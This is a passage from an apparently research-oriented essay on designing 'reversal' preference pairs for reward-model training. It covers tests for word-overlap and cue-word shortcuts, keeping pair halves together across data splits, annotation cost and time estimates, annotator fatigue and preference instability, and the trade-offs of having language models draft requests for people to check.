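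A response-only model will score 50% on the complete set unless part of a pair is missing or someone entered a label wrongly, so it isn't a useful test of the set. Any remaining shortcuts have to involve the request, so the tests must involve it too.

The simplest one counts shared words. Let o(x, y) be the number of distinctive words that request x and response y have in common. For the tenant's request x₁, the homeowner's request x₂, the beans y₁ and the hydrangea y₂, calculate

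[o(x₁, y₁) − o(x₁, y₂)] + [o(x₂, y₂) − o(x₂, y₁)].

This is the crossed difference again, with word counts in place of reward scores. Both requests and both responses contain "fence", so that word cancels out. The rejected draft with "permanent" gives a total of 1, because it shares that word only with the hydrangea response. The final version gives 0.

Across the whole set, positive and negative totals should be about equally common. Among 500 reversals with nonzero totals, chance alone would usually keep the positive share between about 46% and 54%. A share of 65% would mean that word matching solves much of the data, and the collectors should look for the words responsible.

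An embedding model can run the same test on meaning instead of exact words. It would catch a request for something "lasting" paired with a response that says "permanent". A high score is harder to interpret here, because a good response is often legitimately close in meaning to its request. It would be more informative to report a reward model's accuracy separately on the reversals that word matching and embeddings get wrong, because a model that does well on those must be using something else.

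Cue words are a different problem because they needn't appear in either response. Suppose 60 requests contain the word "brief" and the shorter response wins in 57 of them. A reward model can learn to prefer short responses whenever the request contains "brief", regardless of what the responses say. Writers should keep the word, because people do ask for brief answers, but they could add requests that contain it and call for a longer response, such as "My teacher said my last summary was too brief." If the longer response won in 20 such requests, the shorter one would win in 57 of 80 cases, or 71% instead of 95%. To find cue words, someone can check, for each common word in the requests, whether one kind of response nearly always wins when that word is present, such as the longer one, the more formal one or the one with a list.

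The style of a request can also reveal which response wins. If the first request in each pair comes from a real user and the second from a paid writer, the first may have typing errors and the second may not. Real users' requests will often favour the response that most people prefer, so a reward model could learn to choose the popular response when the request looks natural and the other one when it looks staged. This is a realistic worry because BERT could often tell original film reviews from revised ones in Kaushik and colleagues' work. Having the same person rewrite both requests would remove most of the difference, and a classifier trained to tell first requests from second ones could show how much remains.

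### Keeping the halves together

All of these guarantees depend on complete pairs. Suppose collectors write 1,000 reversals in which one response is longer than the other. The checks reject 200 of the requests that favour the shorter response, perhaps because writers struggle to come up with reasons for wanting a short one, and none that favour the longer response. If the collectors keep the other halves of those 200 pairs, the longer response wins 1,000 comparisons and the shorter one wins 800, so always choosing the longer response is right 55.6% of the time. If they instead drop the whole pair whenever one half fails, each response wins 800 comparisons and always choosing the longer one is right 50% of the time.

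Kaushik and colleagues and Pitis and colleagues both followed this stricter rule. Training on a randomly chosen half of each pair, as Pitis and colleagues did, doesn't reintroduce the problem. Filters applied to each comparison separately, such as HelpSteer3's disagreement rule, can cause it. For reversals, that rule would have to remove both comparisons whenever annotators disagreed too much on either one.

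The same families have to stay together when someone divides the data into training and test sets. Suppose the tenant's comparison is in the training set and the homeowner's is in the test set. A reward model that has memorised "beans beat hydrangea" will get the test comparison wrong, so its score will be lower than its accuracy on new pairs. If the test set instead contains a paraphrase of the tenant's request, the model can answer correctly from memory, and its score will be too high.

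A writer's habits can also appear in both the training and test sets. If one writer always makes the tenant want the quick solution, a reward model could learn this. In their memorisation study, Verhoeven and colleagues held out whole users so that one person's preferences couldn't leak from training into testing. They also found that reward models had memorised comparisons from less educated participants in Community Alignment, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The test set for reversals should therefore come from writers who contributed nothing to the training set, and each round of recruitment should supply writers for both sets.

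## What does it cost, and what does it ask of annotators?

A handwritten reversal needs one person to invent a request and several others to check it. Published prices and times for similar jobs, such as editing a review or comparing two responses, give a rough idea of what a reversal would cost.

### Editing an example

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check. In pilot tests, workers spent about five minutes revising a film review and four revising a sentence for natural language inference. The study cost $10,778 and produced about 11,500 edits for the final data sets, or about 94 cents per edit. That figure excludes the researchers' time, including their inspection of the reviews over four weeks. It also reflects 2019 wages. Five minutes for $0.65 works out to $7.80 an hour, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recently paid $14 an hour.

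Experts can work faster. For most of their contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Parsing took 15 minutes per example because the annotation is complicated. But expert time can be expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Snorkel AI typically paid legal experts $100 to $150 an hour, so three minutes cost $5 to $7.50.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had crowd workers change yes/no questions about a passage by up to four words to try to flip the answer. An edited question cost $0.20, and they assumed that a new one would cost $0.60. At those prices, $900 buys either 1,500 new questions or 750 new questions with three edits of each, for 3,000 in all. They estimated that the set with edits would give results about 10% better on expert-edited questions and 5% better on questions from another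 collection. Edits remained worthwhile up to about 60% of the price of a new question.

Reversals probably don't save effort in this way. Changing a single word can flip the answer to a yes/no question, but a reversal requires inventing a believable user who wants something different and then labeling the responses under both requests.

### Comparing two responses

The time a judgment takes depends largely on how much there is to read. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute to judge a response in a conversation. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), they took a median of 5.2 minutes to compare two 450-word stories on six qualities. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent about seven minutes choosing between long answers to deliberately hard questions.

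Prices vary just as widely. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports paying about €15 an hour, with annotators expected to judge six pairs of programs in that time, or about €2.50 per judgment. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark about long videos, annotators spent 87 hours at an average of $8.23 an hour. Three people judged each of 152 pairs, so a pair cost about $4.70.

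Researchers can also badly underestimate how long annotation takes. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) set pay at $1.45 for 20 two-way choices, based on an estimate of ten minutes. Workers needed 26.1 minutes on average, so they earned $3.33 an hour instead of the planned $8.70. A short pilot with real items would have revealed the underestimate.

Language models can produce preference data for far less money than human annotators. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference pair costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on what an earlier project paid its crowd workers. They also had one small open model write conversations with two candidate responses, and another vote 32 times on each pair. These pairs cost about 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. Almost all of the money went to voting,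 with writing accounting for only $16 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models on synthetic pairs and on human ones, and had a judge compare the models' answers with reference answers. A few hundred dollars of synthetic data brought most of the improvement, and spending more added little or did harm. Human data on helpfulness overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and for only two of the three models, while human data on summaries never caught up.

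These results come from ordinary preference data and small models, so they don't show where machine-written reversals would stop helping. They also show that human labels vary in quality. Training on SHP, the Reddit data in which Mao and colleagues tested length reversals, made all three language models worse.

### The time for one usable comparison

Suppose writing the second request takes w minutes. Then k raters each spend a minutes judging both halves of the reversal, and the collectors keep a fraction y of the drafts. Each draft uses w + ka minutes, and each draft they keep supplies two comparisons. The time per usable comparison is therefore

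(w + ka) / (2y).

With w = 6, k = 3, a = 5 and y = 0.7, this gives

(6 + 3 × 5) / (2 × 0.7) = 21 / 1.4 = 15 minutes.

An ordinary comparison with three 3-minute labels takes nine minutes, while one from a reversal takes 15. At $14 an hour, the ordinary comparison would cost $2.10 and the one from a reversal $3.50. A set of 10,000 would cost $21,000 if it were ordinary and $35,000 if it came from reversals. All of these inputs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the time spent finding two good responses.

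The next table makes one input at a time twice as unfavourable.

| Change | Minutes per usable comparison |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0 |
| Writing takes 12 minutes | 19.3 |
| Each rater needs 10 minutes | 25.7 |
| Six raters instead of three | 25.7 |
| Only 35% of drafts are good enough | 30.0 |

The share of drafts kept matters most, because rejected drafts also take time to write and check. Checking matters more than writing because it takes 15 of the 21 minutes spent on each draft.

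Kaushik and colleagues kept about 91% of their inference data, a share that would cut the time to 11.5 minutes. *PairPref* is a closer precedent because it changes the situation and keeps the replies fixed. The researchers revised the situations in 107 of the 200 pairs that two annotators later checked. If they had discarded those pairs instead, y would have been 0.465 and the time 22.6 minutes.

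Revision made many of the pairs usable, and the two annotators then agreed in 99.25% of the situations on whether the preference applied. But in 16 of the revised pairs, both annotators found the opposite contrast from the original labels. A rewritten request therefore needs new labels, even if the change looks small.

The formula also assumes that each rater reads the responses once and judges both halves. In the proposed procedure, nobody sees both requests, so each half needs its own raters. With two separate 3-minute labels, a is 6 and the result rises to 17.1 minutes.

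Collectors can recover that time without changing the majority verdict by asking for a third label only when the first two differ. If labellers are right 90% of the time and make independent errors, the first two differ on 18% of requests. Each request then needs 2.18 labels on average instead of 3, and the time falls to 13.6 minutes. The same method would shorten an ordinary comparison from 9 minutes to about 6.5.

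Having ten people judge every pair of responses without seeing a request, at two minutes each, would add about 14 minutes of annotator time per usable comparison. Checking only one draft in ten this way would add 1.4 minutes and still reveal a widespread problem.

With the original inputs, five ordinary comparisons take as many hours to collect as three from reversals. Each comparison from a reversal therefore has to improve a reward model about two thirds more than an ordinary one to justify the extra time. The experiments by Pitis and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues can't show whether it does, because they didn't compare data sets that took equal time to collect.

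### What makes the work tiring

Inventing a different user is harder than choosing between two texts, and people who do it repeatedly fall back on familiar solutions. Kaushik and colleagues found eight common patterns in the film reviews their workers revised. Some workers changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and others put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. Someone writing dozens of requests might keep making the user a beginner or someone in a hurry. Even if every request were sensible, the reward model's training data would have too little variety. Khashabi and colleagues recommend using a diverse group of writers and giving them thought-provoking suggestions. Collectors could also limit how often one writer uses the same kind of reason.

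Annotators have to read closely because both responses are good and the deciding fact may be a few words in the request. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, people spent another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item going back over their judgments and explaining them aloud. In the study of text spans, marking good and bad passages during the comparison added only 36 seconds, about 9%. Its annotators had already read both responses carefully to make the choice, so a brief reason written at that point should take much less time than a separate interview.

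Attention checks also take up paid time. *PlaylistEval* used them for 10% of its items and discarded all ratings from anyone who failed one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of failed checks, incomplete responses or other abnormal behaviour. A project with 10% checks and the same removal rate would need about 32% more paid time per usable label. This would apply to ordinary comparisons too.

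Annotators can also become less careful over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two of the students also gave the same label in increasingly long runs, which suggests that they were labeling without much thought.

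Labelling speed did not predict agreement, but agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches overlapped with university deadlines, so the students may have been tired or distracted. They may also have conferred when they worked at the same time, which would raise agreement without improving the labels.

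Collectors should check agreement after every batch, since the average for the whole project would hide a decline in agreement. Showing responses in random order also helps, because a tired labeller who always picks the response on the left then adds noise instead of a consistent preference for one kind of response.

Labelling time may still contain useful information. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, but compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's judgments. This is necessary because people read at very different speeds. In the study of stories, individual medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and the researchers kept the data from one fast annotator who was a professional reader. With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the data. Real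 times are noisier, but a long delay could help collectors find requests that need another look.

### Do people have a stable preference to report?

Some requests give people little reason to prefer one response over another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 683 cases in PRISM where one person rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. The "tie" option in the proposed procedure would suit items like this.

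Averages can be stable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot responses and repeatedly split the judgments into random halves. The overall preferences from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. That is reassuring for a ranking based on many judgments, but less so for a reversal, which depends on two particular labels.

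A stricter rule would keep only strong preferences, which people repeat more reliably. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this for its experiments and kept 291 comparisons from 821 judgments. Even more drafts would fail if a reversal had to meet the same standard under both requests.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their stated preference is switched. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. After ten of the choices, they saw one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why they had chosen it. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response they had rejected.

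Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% interval 86% to 94%). One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose the one that linked the name to Venus. After the swap, the page showed them the other explanation, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and they praised its "specific and accurate information".

The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The swap came after the choice, when participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in many cases only in a questionnaire at the end, so some may have noticed without objecting.

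The experiment does cast doubt on reasons that people write after choosing, since they may describe whatever response is on the screen instead of recalling why they chose it. For a reversal, labellers could first note what the user needs, then choose while both responses are visible. The labeller for the tenant's request might write "cover by summer, leaving in October" before choosing the beans.

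Wu also trained reward models on data with deliberately swapped labels. Swapping 10% at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so an ordinary test would barely reveal the damage. But the correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.22, and to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Poor labels can therefore strengthen the length shortcut that reversals are supposed to weaken.

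Errors on close comparisons did the most harm. Swapping the 30% of labels with the narrowest score gaps flipped 40% of the model's preferences on test data, compared with 23% when the 30% with the widest gaps were swapped. This is another reason to discard reversals between near-ties, even though discarding them lowers the share of drafts kept.

### Letting a model draft and people check

A language model can write the second request in seconds. Suppose a person then spends one minute reading the draft before it goes to the raters. The table uses the same formula, with five minutes per rater.

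| Arrangement | Raters | Drafts kept | Minutes per usable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the request | 3 | 70% | 15.0 |
| A model writes it | 3 | 70% | 11.4 |
| A model writes it and removes weak drafts first | 3 | 90% | 8.9 |
| The same, with one rater | 1 | 90% | 3.3 |

Having the model only write drafts saves less than a quarter of the time because people still do all the checking. If the model also removes weak drafts, the work takes about as long as an ordinary comparison. Pitis and colleagues could discard nearly three quarters of their starting requests because no person had spent time on them. The method in the last row saves much more time, but it gives up the protection of a majority vote.

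*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides some evidence for dividing the work. On objective tasks, people working without language models reached 81% agreement, while language models with human curation reached 87%. Adding retrieved examples raised this to 93%. On more subjective tasks, the corresponding figures were 76%, 77% and 84%. Most of the gain from combining human curation with a model came on objective tasks, where tools can check facts. Deciding what a particular user would want is closer to a subjective task.

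Showing people the model's answer is riskier. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, and gave some of the workers suggestions from a language model. In the main data set, workers without suggestions took 54 seconds per quotation, and those with suggestions took 66 to 91. Part of the difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions helped.

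The suggestions also changed the labels. A majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they worked without seeing them, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. High agreement among people who have seen the same suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the suggestion is right.

Blind labelling prevents this kind of anchoring, but it can't correct a narrow choice of requests. A model might keep generating requests involving students and busy parents, and raters could approve every one without noticing what was missing from the set.

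Using a second model as a checker may not help either, because models can share biases. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examines inference data written by three language models. Classifiers trained only on the hypotheses in one model's data did much better on other models' data than on human-written SNLI. The models' text evidently contained similar clues, such as entailed sentences that started with "There".

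To keep more human variety, a person could choose the user's situation in a few words, such as "bought the house, hates gardening", and let the model turn it into a request. Gardner and colleagues warn that seeing a model's output while editing can bias people toward its quirks, so the person should write the note before seeing any model output. People could also write some requests themselves. If they wrote a fifth of the set and a model drafted and filtered the rest, each usable comparison would take about 10 minutes on average. Keeping some of the handwritten reversals for testing would show whether a reward model trained on the model's drafts can handle requests that people invent.
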